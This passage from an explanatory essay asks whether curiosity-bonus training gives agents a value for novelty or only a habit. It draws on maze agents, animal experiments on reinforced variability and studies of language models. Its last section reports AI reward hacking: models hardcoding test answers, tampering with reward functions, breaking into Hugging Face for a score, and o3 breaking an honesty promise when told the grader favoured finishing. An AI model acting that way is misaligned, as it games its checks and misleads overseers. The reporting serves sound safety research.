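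Parisi and colleagues tested a condition close to this one, in which they did not reset the counts and the bonus shrank towards zero during training. After training in a world of rooms with unlocked doors, these agents chose each of their seven actions 13.6 to 16.0 per cent of the time, where chance would give 14.3. Agents trained with resets moved forward 49 per cent of the time and used the door-opening action 26 per cent of the time.

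The training program also included a small incentive for random choices. With the bonus almost gone, this incentive may have been the main influence on the policy, which would explain why the agents ended up close to chance. The action frequencies come from the end of training, so they don't show whether the agents learned to explore and then lost the ability or never learned it.

The Mario agent that trained further on the third level is a clearer case of loss, because it could get much farther there before its bonus nearly ran out. But the updates that degraded its policy could have erased a value as easily as a habit.

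### What fading would show

An agent that stops exploring once the bonus is removed may still have valued novelty. With frozen weights, if the agent stops while much of the maze is still unexplored, and it has a memory that lets it recognise this, it probably wasn't exploring for the sake of novelty. But if it slows down as the maze becomes familiar and starts exploring again when a new wing opens, the slowdown is evidence that it responds to novelty.

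If training continues after the bonus is removed, it changes the agent. An agent that later stops exploring may have valued novelty when the bonus ended and then been trained out of it. Researchers can't infer from the later behaviour what the agent was like when the bonus ended, but they could examine a copy frozen at that point.

Exploration can also disappear from an agent's behaviour while its cause remains in the network. In the second stage of their work, Parisi and colleagues gave agents a task and added together two sets of scores for each action:

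π(a | s) = softmax(f_task + f_explore)

The softmax function turns the combined scores into probabilities. The researchers froze the pretrained policy, which produced the exploration scores, and trained only the part that produced the task scores. At first, the agent mostly followed the exploration scores, but as it found task rewards, it gradually came to follow the task scores instead.

If an agent can open a box or leave it alone, and its exploration score is 2 higher for opening, it opens the box 88 per cent of the time. If the task score then becomes 3 higher for leaving the box alone, the agent opens it only 27 per cent of the time, although the exploratory part of the network hasn't changed. Where the task scores for the two actions are equal, it would still open boxes 88 per cent of the time. An ordinary network doesn't keep the two parts separate, but further training could still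 outweigh a tendency to explore without erasing it.

An agent that understood its training might deliberately explore less to protect its values, like the agent that picks blueberries so that it can keep wanting raspberries. For such an agent, a decline in exploration is even weaker evidence that it has stopped valuing novelty.

### How much each result should change the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a result should shift someone's opinion:

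odds after = odds before × P(result | value) / P(result | habit)

Suppose a researcher thinks an agent is equally likely to value novelty or to have an exploratory habit. The researcher freezes the agent's weights, makes small changes to the maze, and finds that the agent still explores. For illustration, suppose the chance of this result is 95 per cent if the agent values novelty and 90 per cent if it has a habit. The result then raises the probability that the agent values novelty from 50 to about 51 per cent. If the agent had stopped exploring, that probability would have fallen to about 33 per cent. Stopping is the more informative result, but it is unlikely under either explanation.

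Now suppose the agent can reach new rooms only by pulling a lever it has never used, after seeing that the lever opens a wall. An agent that valued novelty might pull it with probability 0.8, and one with only an exploratory habit with probability 0.1. If the agent pulls the lever, the odds that it values novelty move to 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. The researcher would need about 39 independent results of the weaker kind to shift the odds as far. Watching the same agent explore 39 times wouldn't provide them, because an agent that explored from habit yesterday will probably do so again today.

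The same reasoning applies to other things a researcher might see:

| Observation | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| A frozen agent goes on exploring its training maze | Nothing |
| A frozen agent explores new layouts | A memorised route |
| A frozen agent explores more than a matched agent that never had a bonus | The task reward as the only cause |
| A frozen agent explores less as a maze becomes familiar, and more when a new part opens | A habit that ignores what is new |
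| A frozen agent uses unfamiliar means to reach a new place | A habit, and a rule that covers only familiar actions |
| An agent changes its behaviour as soon as the bonus stops, before any update | A policy that receives no information about the bonus |
| Exploration continues through further training that doesn't penalise it | Nothing |

The researcher should also weigh each of these results against explanations other than a habit. An agent whose goal is to get far from its starting point might pull the lever too, perhaps with probability 0.7. If the researcher had thought this goal as likely as valuing novelty, seeing the agent pull the lever would move the odds only to 8 to 7 in favor of valuing novelty.

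## Animals rewarded for new behaviour, and what they do when the reward stops

The closest biological parallel to a curiosity bonus is giving an animal food for doing something it has not done recently. Researchers have trained dolphins, pigeons and rats this way since the 1960s. In some of the pigeon and rat experiments, they then stopped giving food and recorded what the animals did.

### Two dolphins at Sea Life Park

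The work began by accident at Sea Life Park, an oceanarium in Hawaii. Trainers wanted to show audiences how they start to train a new behaviour. At each of four daily shows, they chose a different behaviour by Malia, a rough-toothed dolphin, marked it with a whistle and gave her a fish. Pryor and Chase (2014) recount in *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior* that Malia soon began to offer behaviours nobody had trained. She coasted across the tank on her back with her tail in the air, and she drew long lines in the silt with her dorsal fin.

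Pryor, Haag and O'Reilly repeated the procedure with Hou, a young dolphin new to experiments, and published the results in 1969 as *The Creative Porpoise*. They planned to reward a new type of movement in each session. At first Hou mostly repeated itself. When the trainers stopped rewarding a simple leap, it leapt, landed upside down and circled back, and went through this sequence 25 times in 12.5 minutes without earning a fish. On the 16th day, Hou suddenly became very active. It did 44 mid-air flips, mixed with older behaviours and three others that the trainers had never seen from it. The trainers stopped after 33 sessions, when the behaviours had become too complex for them to tell apart.

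The trainers did not always follow their plan, because Hou sometimes stopped responding unless they also rewarded old behaviours. In *The Creative Porpoise Revisited*, Holth (2012) re-examines the original report and questions whether it shows that the fish rewards reinforced novelty itself.

Gregory Bateson, who worked next door to the park, believed that the dolphin Malia had learned something more general, namely that the trainer wanted something new (Guddemi, 2023). If he was right, she had more than a habit, but she may still have produced new behaviour only because it brought her fish.

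Both dolphins went on doing unusual things after the experiment. Hou learned to leap over partitions to reach other dolphins, and Malia once slid across six feet of wet pavement to tap a trainer on the ankle. These stories are poor evidence that either dolphin valued novelty, since wanting company or attention would explain what the dolphins did. Trainers have since taught other animals, including killer whales and dogs, to do something new on a signal. *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins* (2024) notes that success in the early work varied between individuals.

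### Pigeons and the lag rule

Page and Neuringer (1985) studied pigeons pecking at two keys, so that a computer could check whether each sequence of pecks was new. They used a lag rule, under which a sequence earns food only if it differs from each of a set number of sequences just before it. For example, a bird that pecks left (L) and right (R) in groups of four, under a lag of 2, might do this:

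| Trial | Sequence | Previous two sequences | Food? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | RRRR | LLLL, LLRR | Yes |
| 4 | LLRR | LLRR, RRRR | No |
| 5 | LLLL | RRRR, LLRR | Yes |

On trial 5, the bird earns food for pecking LLLL even though it pecked the same sequence on trial 1, because the rule only requires a sequence to differ from those on the previous two trials. A bird could therefore earn food every time by cycling through three sequences, like the agent that visits the four arms of its maze in a fixed order.

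Page and Neuringer made such a cycle impractical. In their strictest condition, each sequence of eight pecks had to differ from the previous 50. There were 256 possible sequences, and a pigeon would have had to cycle through 51 of them to be rewarded every time. The pigeons still learned to vary, and their pecking came close to random, as Neuringer recounts in *Reinforced Variability in Animals and People* (2004).

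The experiment also had a yoked control, in which the pigeons still had to peck eight times and got food just as often, but it no longer mattered which keys they pecked. Their behaviour became much less varied, and easy sequences such as LLLLLLLL tended to take over. The variety therefore depended on the rule and not just on how often food came.

However, a pigeon can satisfy the rule without keeping track of what is new. If it pecks entirely at random, the chance that a sequence differs from the previous 50 is

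(255/256)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.82

so a bird with no memory of its earlier sequences would earn food on about 82 per cent of trials.

Some evidence suggests that animals can vary their behaviour through a random process, without remembering what they did before. Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, describe an experiment in which pigeons' four-peck sequences had to differ from the previous two. Fewer than 32 per cent of sequences met this rule when the birds could peck freely, but about 75 per cent did when the experimenter imposed a two-second pause after each peck. Alcohol also disrupts animals' ability to repeat a sequence but hardly affects their ability to vary. Pauses and alcohol should both make earlier pecks harder to remember, so an animal that relied on memory to vary its pecks ought to have done worse. Neuringer takes these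 results as signs of a random process inside the animal. However, the pauses may have helped simply because they interrupted the pigeons' tendency to peck rapidly at a single key.

### What happens when the food stops

Animals' behaviour becomes more varied when food rewards stop, even if they were never rewarded for varying it. Stahlman, Roberts and Blaisdell (2010) call this the "best-established generalization about variation". In a classic experiment, rats earned food by poking their noses anywhere along a 50-centimetre slot. They settled on one or a few places, but their pokes spread out again once the food stopped. Benavides, Escobar and colleagues recently found a similar effect on where rats respond (*Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*). Anselme and Güntürkün (2026) argue that this increase in variation is an evolved strategy for surviving in unpredictable environments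 (*Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*). An animal whose usual source of food has failed may find another by trying something else.

Extinction results are hard to interpret. If a pigeon trained to vary its behaviour goes on doing so after the food stops, it may have kept what it learned, or it may be reacting to the loss of food. Stahlman and colleagues add that training and extinction differ in other ways, such as how much food the animal expects and how often it responds.

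Neuringer, Kornell and Olufs (2001) compared three groups of rats. The rats used two levers and a key to make three-response sequences, of which 27 were possible. Rats in one group earned food for a sequence if it made up no more than 5 per cent of their recent sequences. A yoked group got food as often as the first group, whatever sequences it made, and a third group had to repeat one particular sequence. All three groups then had four sessions without food.

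When the reward stopped, the rats responded much less, but the order of their preferences hardly changed. The sequences most common in training stayed the most common, while the rarest became somewhat more frequent. This happened in all three groups, so the increase in variety does not show that the rats trained to vary had come to like varying.

Pigeons gave a different result over a longer period. Galizio, Frye and colleagues (2018), in *Persistence and Relapse of Reinforced Behavioral Variability*, measured variety with a statistic called the U-value:

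U = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ n

where n is the number of possible sequences and pᵢ is the share of trials on which the bird pecked sequence i. U is 0 if the bird always pecks the same sequence and 1 if it pecks every sequence equally often. A bird that divides its trials equally among four of 16 sequences scores 0.5. The measure ignores order, so a bird that pecked all 16 in a fixed cycle would also score 1.

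In one experiment, ten pigeons pecked four-peck sequences under two key colours. Under one colour, a sequence had to differ from the previous ten to earn food. Under the other, food came at the same rate regardless. After 30 sessions, the researchers stopped the food under both colours for 15 sessions. They then gave two free portions at the start of each period under a colour, but no food for varying. The table gives the average number of different sequences, out of 16, in each block of five sessions:

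| Training | End of training | First block without food | Last block without food | Free food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food for varying | 14.1 | 14.8 | 8.8 | 14.0 |
| Food regardless of variety | 6.3 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 9.8 |

Variety under the yoked colour rose when the food first stopped, as the older research would predict, but by the end it had fallen under both colours. The figures for the last block exclude four birds that had almost stopped pecking, and a bird that pecks less has fewer chances to produce different sequences. However, the U-values, which the researchers pooled over five sessions to reduce this problem, also fell.

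In another experiment, 12 pigeons earned food for varying their behaviour under each of two colours. The researchers then stopped the food under one colour for ten sessions. Variety fell slightly under that colour only, and recovered when the food returned. A bird that valued variety for its own sake would have had no obvious reason to vary less when the food stopped.

Galizio and colleagues suggest that the rats and pigeons may differ because the rats had only four sessions without food. Variety may rise at first because the food has stopped, then fall as the animal loses what it learned about varying its behaviour.

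They also tested for resurgence, the return of an old behaviour after a newer one stops earning food. Five pigeons first earned food for varying their sequences and then, for 25 sessions, for repeating recent ones. When the food stopped, the average number of different sequences rose from 8.8 to 14.8. It also rose, from 8.4 to 12.6, in five other pigeons that had earned food for repeating throughout the experiment, and the two groups' U-values increased by similar amounts. Without the second group, the researchers could easily have mistaken a general reaction to losing food for resurgence.

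### Whether food rewards variety itself

Neuringer believes that reward can shape how varied behaviour is, as it can how hard a rat presses a lever. *The Predictably Unpredictable Operant* (Neuringer and Jensen, 2012) says that trainers can reinforce particular levels of variability. In support of this view, stricter lag rules generally produce more variety, and animals can learn to vary their behaviour when they see one signal and repeat it when they see another.

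Nergaard and Holth think variety is a by-product of reinforcement and extinction. On their account, food makes a pigeon more likely to repeat the pecks that earned it. Under a lag rule, repetition earns nothing, so that tendency weakens and the pigeon's behaviour becomes more varied. Some other pattern then earns food, and the process starts again. The pigeon therefore goes through many short periods of extinction and never has to learn anything about variety. An agent without memory changes in a similar way when its bonus for one room shrinks and training shifts it to another.

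They also argue that the yoked control cannot distinguish between the two accounts, because both predict low variety in that condition. A yoked pigeon can peck LLLLLLLL all day and still get food from time to time, so it never has to give up a favourite sequence.

Their case draws on work by Armando Machado. In *Behavioral Variability and Frequency-Dependent Selection* (Machado, 1992), pigeons pecked almost at random when a lag rule applied to four-peck sequences. But when a single peck was more likely to earn food on whichever key, left or right, they had pecked less often, they alternated between the keys. After long training, other pigeons settled into fixed cycles under lags of 1 and 5 but not under a lag of 10. This evidence suggests that pigeons resort to near-random pecking when the rule is too demanding for a simple routine.

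Machado (1997) also gave pigeons food for switching between keys often enough, without requiring any variety, and their sequences varied about as much as under a lag rule. Lag rules may therefore produce variety by rewarding switching. But in a later experiment with shorter sequences, rewarding switches was not enough to produce variety. In the resurgence experiment by Galizio and colleagues, after the food stopped, the pigeons trained only to repeat also produced a larger number of different sequences while switching keys less often.

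Page and Neuringer also objected to the by-product account because they could not teach their pigeons to repeat an eight-peck sequence, and a bird that cannot repeat a sequence can hardly have its repetition extinguished. Nergaard and Holth reply that extinction may act on single pecks or pairs of pecks. Some pigeons also satisfied a lag rule on every trial in a session, which is awkward for the by-product account because it left no failed repetitions to drive extinction. Nergaard and Holth suggest that these birds may have found a fixed cycle or learned how often to switch.

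The by-product account explains some details that Neuringer's does not obviously predict. After earning food, rats tended to start the next sequence on the lever they had just used, and after a failure they tended to switch levers. Galizio and colleagues say their results support Neuringer's view but are also compatible with the by-product accounts.

Even if Neuringer is right, that would not show that these animals value novelty. A rat that learns to press hard for food may not want to press hard for its own sake.

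### Did any of these animals want novelty?

An experiment with budgerigars comes closest to showing that an animal had a goal. According to Pryor and Chase, the birds earned food for calls that differed enough from up to three previous calls, and one bird met the requirement by pecking the wall of its chamber. It may have done this by chance, but finding an unfamiliar way to satisfy the rule is evidence against mere habit. However, the bird's obvious goal was food rather than novelty.

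Some experiments have also reduced how much animals want the food by feeding them beforehand. According to Galizio and colleagues, this changes how fast the animals respond but seems to have little effect on how varied their responses are. The animals probably respond to get food, and vary their responses because that is how they have learned to get it. These experiments were not full outcome devaluation tests, because varied sequences still earned food.

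A better test would start with two groups, one that earns food for new behaviour and a yoked group that gets the same amount whatever it does. The researcher would feed both groups until they no longer wanted food, and remove the trainer and any other sign that food might come. Each animal would then get two unfamiliar levers that never give food. One would produce a different sight or sound each time it was pressed, and the other would always produce the same one.

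If the training made the animals value novelty, they should prefer the changing lever more strongly than the yoked animals do. An equal preference in both groups would suggest that the animals were already curious before training. The researcher should also record whether the trained animals keep inventing movements, because lag rules reward new actions rather than new surroundings, and an animal could come to enjoy one without the other. None of these experiments included such a test.

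### Where animals differ from trained networks

Galizio and colleagues kept their pigeons at 80 per cent of their normal weight, so the birds already wanted food before they learned that varying their behaviour was a way to get it. Unlike an animal, a network that starts training with random weights has no existing drive for a curiosity bonus to satisfy. Even if every pigeon varied its behaviour only for food, this would therefore be weak evidence that a network could not come to value novelty for its own sake.

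Animals may also be inventive without any training. Pryor and Chase describe a study of 41 rehabilitated orangutans in a natural habitat. Observers identified 18 innovative ways the animals used water, though nobody was rewarding them for novelty. An inventive dolphin may therefore owe some of its inventiveness to its nature rather than to the fish it earned as rewards. A randomly initialised network has no comparable evolved curiosity, so a matched network trained without the bonus makes a cleaner comparison than an untrained dolphin.

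Animals can also tell when food has stopped, and they go on learning. When the food stopped, Galizio and colleagues' pigeons pecked less, and their pecking became more varied at first but eventually less so. Two free portions of food brought the variety back, although varying still earned nothing. The researchers caution that some of this food may have arrived just after a peck, in which case the birds could have been relearning. Either way, the birds could see and eat the food. If a policy is frozen and never received the bonus as an input, removing the bonus should cause neither the early rise in variety nor the later decline.

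## Language models, which know about reward and novelty before this training

A language model starts reinforcement learning with knowledge that a network of random weights lacks, but without a biological drive such as a pigeon's hunger. During pretraining, the first stage of its training, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, some of which is about rewards, exams, explorers and discoveries. By the time reinforcement learning begins, the model can explain what a reward is and suggest solving a problem in a way that nobody in the conversation has tried.

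In the three-weight maze model, the weight for "a bonus is coming" never changed because the policy could not represent that fact. If pretraining had supplied a feature for it, and that feature was active whenever the agent entered a new room, the first update would have added 0.05 to all three weights. The idea of reward would then have gained as much influence as newness or blue doors.

An agent built on a language model can usually also reread the earlier steps of its task as text, so unlike a policy without memory, it can work out which files it has not yet opened.

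### What Turner has changed his mind about

In his 2022 argument, Turner assumed that an agent's early thinking could not be about reward. He no longer endorses this assumption, because language models have the idea of reward before reinforcement learning starts. By his own reasoning, training can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward. He says he missed this because he was mostly picturing a robot that a person trains by pressing a button.

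He gives two other reasons why he now thinks reward optimizers are more likely than he used to. Pretraining text contains the stereotype that clever AIs always try to get reward, and a model that sees itself as a clever AI might behave that way. Shaping what language models prioritise has also been easier than he expected, so a developer could probably make a reward optimizer on purpose, perhaps just by telling a model to be one.

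Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer spontaneously. He would accept that he was wrong if a credible published study found a trained system that met these conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes more reward with the task unfinished over a finished task without the extra reward, more than 70 per cent of the time and across varied tasks.
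- Nobody instructed it to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

A stricter version of the prediction also requires evidence that the behaviour came from reinforcement learning and not from stories about AI in the pretraining text.

The third condition reflects a distinction between two behaviours that people call reward hacking. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to produce work that scores well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into its code. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase the reward for its own sake, for example by rewriting the reward function to return the largest possible number. Turner thinks researchers have seen almost only specification gaming in language models. He cites an experiment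 in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, to modify its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, draws a different distinction in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026). He calls a model reward-seeking if it reasons about what would earn high reward and acts accordingly. It may or may not do anything its designers would object to:

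| Example | Reasons about reward? | Does something unintended? |
|---|---|---|
| A boat in a video game spins in circles to collect points | No | Yes |
| A model could fake its test results but expects a grader to notice, so it does the work | Yes | No |
| A model fakes its test results because it expects more reward | Yes | Yes |
| A model does the work without thinking about reward | No | No |

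Meinke believes that current models are "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. This conflicts less with Turner's view than it seems to, because a model in the second row is reward-seeking by Meinke's definition but may not want to tamper with its reward. It might also prefer finishing the task to getting a high score if it had to choose.

Meinke argues that reward-seeking is more than a set of trained routines, citing an incident in which models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in pursuit of a high score. Training had surely never rewarded that action. If he is right about the cause, the models had learned something general enough to lead them to new ways of pursuing the same goal, which a habit could not do.

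Turner warns against reading too much into what models write. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AIs talk in its pretraining text. It may also want reward, either for some other purpose or for its own sake. The same caution applies to a model that writes "let me try something new". People often write this when they are stuck, and a model could have picked up the phrase without valuing novelty.

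### Why varied training may favour general strategies

If pretraining supplies many possible motives, reinforcement learning may strengthen some more than others. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, try to predict which ones from two factors. The first is how far each motive leads to behaviour that gets that motive reinforced, and the second is how likely the motive was to arise in the first place. They compare this to Bayesian updating, with the second factor as the prior.

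They define a motivation, or "X-seeker", as anything in the network that favours actions predicted to lead to some result X. Even a tendency to close every bracket in a piece of code counts as a motivation.

Their main example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for getting high ratings from a reward model, a second network that rates its answers. An agent that sought reward would do very well in this training. An agent with a long-term goal that it could pursue only after deployment might also do very well, because it would have to earn high reward to be deployed with its goal intact. An agent with a patchwork of narrower motives, such as one for passing tests and another for getting high ratings, could do equally well. Parts of this patchwork could even be fixed routines.

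Mallen and Shlegeris give a reason to expect something more general than a patchwork of narrow routines. An agent's existing routines may not fit an unfamiliar training environment. If the agent can still work out what would earn reward there, training will strengthen whatever led it to act on this. They compare this with the way language models learn general patterns of language instead of memorising each text. But they also think a patchwork could be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward function, and narrow routines have the advantage of needing less reasoning.

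The starting point matters because training can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) expresses this in a formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

Δℓ = k · f · A

Here ℓ measures how strongly the policy favours a behaviour, on a logarithmic scale, and Δℓ is the change after one batch of training. f is the share of attempts in which the behaviour appears, A is how far those attempts score above average, and k is a constant that depends on the training setup. A behaviour that appears in one attempt in five gains 100 times as much per batch as an equally successful one that appears in one attempt in 500, and a behaviour that never appears gains nothing. According to the report, a behaviour's starting frequency and its advantage under the reward together predicted its course through reinforcement learning better than the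 starting frequency alone.

At the start of training with a curiosity bonus, a language model may already reason often about what it has yet to try, while a network with random weights almost never does. This strategy therefore has a large head start in a language model.

*Physics of RL* (Meinke, 2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to study when a general strategy wins. In each environment, the agent makes each attempt either by reasoning about reward or by using local know-how. It has a separate skill level for each approach, and that skill improves faster the more often the agent uses the approach. Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score. Whichever earns more becomes more common, until both are equally good.

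In a single environment, reward-seeking can prevail over local know-how if it earns more at first and the know-how doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also prevail if the two start level and reward-seeking improves faster. If the local know-how becomes good enough early on, the agent has little to gain from thinking about reward.

Adding environments changes the race because learning can transfer from one to another. For illustration, suppose that each environment adds 1 to the rate at which the agent learns an approach there. Each of the other environments adds 0.2 to the rate for the general strategy, but only 0.02 to the rate for local know-how:

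| Number of environments | Learning rate of the general strategy | Learning rate of local know-how |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 20.8 | 2.98 |

The two approaches start out equal, but with 100 environments the general strategy improves about seven times as fast. In Meinke's simulations, more varied training could therefore make up for an agent reasoning about reward less often at the start. The less often it did so, the more environments it took for that reasoning to become dominant.

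This result depends on the assumptions that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and that it transfers at least as well as local skills. Meinke acknowledges that the model is unrealistic in other ways. For example, getting better at the task in the ordinary way doesn't improve the reward-seeking approach in the model. One commenter points out that thinking about the grader should take extra effort, which may not be worthwhile if it only leads the agent to use the same local skills.

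Later work has begun to measure these pressures in real models. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and test it on several models and training setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

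*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology for a similar purpose. In its standard form, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

where z is the level of a trait in an individual, w is the number of its offspring, and a bar marks an average. The first term covers selection, the tendency of individuals with more of the trait to leave more or fewer offspring. The second covers changes in the trait between parent and offspring.

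For a language model, the individuals are its answers, and the trait might be how active some internal feature is. Suppose half the answers are right and have a feature level of 0.6, while the other half are wrong and have a level of 0.4. If only the right answers "reproduced", the covariance would be 0.05 and the average w would be 0.5, so selection would raise the average level by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6. This would happen even if the feature had not helped the model get the answers right. Geneticists call the same effect hitchhiking when a gene spreads because it sits near a useful one.

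In one experiment, researchers trained a model on school maths problems and tracked several of its internal features. The direction in which selection moved each feature was associated with that feature's initial correlation with reward, though some features moved further than others. This supports the worry about correlate goals in curiosity training, because anything active in the network when the agent finds something new could become more common along with novelty-seeking.

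### "Seek what is new" as a general strategy

None of these models is about curiosity, so applying them to a curiosity bonus is an inference. But Meinke says much of his analysis could cover other patterns of thought that help in a large enough part of training, such as the instrumental pursuit of power. Seeking novelty could be another such pattern.

A language-model agent might earn a curiosity bonus in online shops, code repositories and text adventures. It can earn the bonus by opening every category of goods in a shop, reading each file in a repository or trying every exit in an adventure. Each of these routines works in only one kind of environment, but the strategy "check what you have already seen, then do what is most likely to show you something else" works in all three, and the model could have stated it before curiosity training began. Training in any of the environments would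 strengthen this strategy, while each routine would be strengthened mostly by training in the environment where it works.

In a maze where everything new lies behind a door, an agent that learns only to go through doors gets as much reward as one that searches for novelty in general. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect a general strategy from a language model trained in many settings than from a maze agent trained in one.

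A model that follows such a strategy could also come close to valuing novelty. A maze agent that has never pulled a lever may have no way to predict what the lever will do. A language model has read about levers, search boxes and administrator menus, so it can choose an unfamiliar action because it expects the action to lead somewhere new. It remains unclear whether it would do so without some further goal.

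Reward-seeking also works everywhere, and in ordinary training it usually earns more than seeking novelty alone. Suppose the agent can open either a familiar page that contains the answer to its task, for a task reward of 1 and a bonus of 0.1, or a new page that earns only a bonus of 0.5. An agent that cared only about novelty would open the new page and earn 0.5, while a reward-seeker would open the familiar page and earn 1.1. Training on the total reward therefore works against an exclusive interest in novelty, although an agent that valued both novelty and finishing its tasks could earn as much as the reward-seeker.

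The model may also have started with a strong tendency towards instrumental exploration, since people often write about looking around to solve a problem. This would explain the behaviour that earns the bonus without assuming that training created a new value. But Mallen and Shlegeris describe how a means can become an end. If an agent pursues reward for the sake of a distant goal, and training never requires it to do anything but pursue reward, its reasoning about that goal may gradually disappear. By the same reasoning, an agent that explored to solve its tasks might come to pursue exploration for its own sake if training kept rewarding exploration whether or not the agent solved them.

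### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The clearest experimental evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a general motive in language models concerns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how much the behaviour of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 depends on its beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

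Simply telling the model what the grader wants would not be a good test. It might not believe a strange instruction, or it might guess that someone is testing it and do whatever it thinks the tester wants to see. The researchers instead changed its beliefs through further training on invented documents, in these steps:

1. They wrote a description of a fictional world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as the model's users, prefers the opposite.
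2. A language model turned the description into thousands of documents, including news articles, internal memos and blog posts. There were about 4,600 for each authority.
3. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

The documents describe only what each authority prefers, not how AI systems behave, because the model might otherwise copy the behaviour it read about. Most of the preferences are about trivial points of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

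Setting the grader against another authority solves a problem that appeared in early trials. A model that learned that its grader likes double quotation marks might start using them because it assumed that users like them too. If the documents say that users prefer single ones, this explanation no longer works. The measure is the difference in log-odds between the two copies:

gap = log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

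where p₁ is how often the first copy does what its documents say the grader prefers, and p₂ is how often the second copy does the same thing when its documents say the grader prefers the opposite. A model that ignores the grader and the other authority has a gap of zero.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model had learned to please. They then applied it to checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

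In one task, the model has promised to be honest but can finish the job only by breaking its promise. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the job while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the job | Grader rewards honesty | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
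| Later | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The later checkpoint's behaviour depended on what the documents said about the grader, which would not be true of a fixed habit of finishing the job. The choice was often explicit in its written reasoning. It broke its promise about as often under the first set of documents as it had before reading any, which suggests that it already acted as though finishing the job was what counted.

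The earlier checkpoint is harder to interpret, because both sets of documents made it break promises much less often. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the discussion of honesty in the documents made the model more honest in general. They also found the upward trend in an average over 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied between evaluations. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little over the run, so the later checkpoints were not just more easily influenced by documents of any kind.

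In another experiment, training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. The researchers had not trained it to care about the grader's taste in code, so learning to cheat seems to have strengthened something broader than a few tricks.

These results don't show that o3 wanted reward for its own sake, because the definition that Højmark and colleagues use also covers a model that wants the grader's approval as a means, for instance to avoid being changed. The researchers also limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested.

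In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to a different model, Olmo 3, and did not reproduce the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards.

One failed replication on another model counts against the idea that this kind of training always produces reward-seeking, though it does not disprove the o3 result. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to favour a general strategy, which would be consistent with Meinke's model. The documents may also have changed Olmo's beliefs too little to affect its work. Højmark and colleagues had this problem, as their models often failed to recall the new beliefs in some environments.

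The o3 experiment is encouraging for the study of curiosity because it shows that researchers can detect a motive that ordinary training performance would hide. Their method could be adapted to beliefs about where new things are. But the motive they found was an interest in the grader. If training with a curiosity bonus had the same effect, a language model might explore because it believed exploring scores well, and stop once it believed otherwise.

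### Curiosity and diversity bonuses for language models

Developers have a practical reason to reward language models for variety. If a model already solves most problems with one method, reinforcement learning strengthens its tendency to use that method, and the model may stop trying others that would work better on harder problems.

One simple remedy is a diversity bonus. The training program asks the model for several answers to the same question, sorts them by method, and gives each answer a bonus equal to the share of the other answers that used a different method. To avoid paying for nonsense, it gives the bonus only to correct answers:

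r = c · (1 + β · d)

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, d is the share of the other answers that differ, and β again sets how much the bonus counts. Suppose the model writes eight correct answers, six using algebra and two using a diagram, and β is 0.5. Each algebra answer differs from two of the other seven and gets a reward of about 1.14. Each diagram answer differs from six of the other seven and gets about 1.43, so training makes diagrams more common.

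The model writes each answer without seeing the other seven, so it cannot deliberately choose a method that the others have not used. It can only choose more randomly. If both methods work equally well, training pushes the model towards using each half the time, at which point both earn the same reward.

If the bonus were removed and the model's weights frozen, the model would still choose a diagram half the time, no matter how familiar diagrams had become. The pigeons similarly pecked almost at random under a strict lag rule. Varied answers after such training are therefore very weak evidence that a model values novelty.

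A bonus that depends on what the agent has already encountered in its current task, like the one in *Never Give Up*, is a better candidate, as long as the agent can read its own history.

Neither the simulated chemistry study nor Tian and colleagues' work on web applications shows whether a language model trained with a curiosity bonus would keep seeking new things after the bonus stopped. The chemistry agents never lost their bonus, and the web agent learned by imitation, without one.

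A comparison with a matched model that never received the bonus matters even more for language models than for maze agents. A language model may explore well without curiosity training, as Gemini did in Tian and colleagues' test, or simply because it was prompted to. If a model trained with a curiosity bonus kept looking for new things after the bonus was removed, it might be doing only what it could already do after pretraining.

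## Tests that would tell a value from a habit

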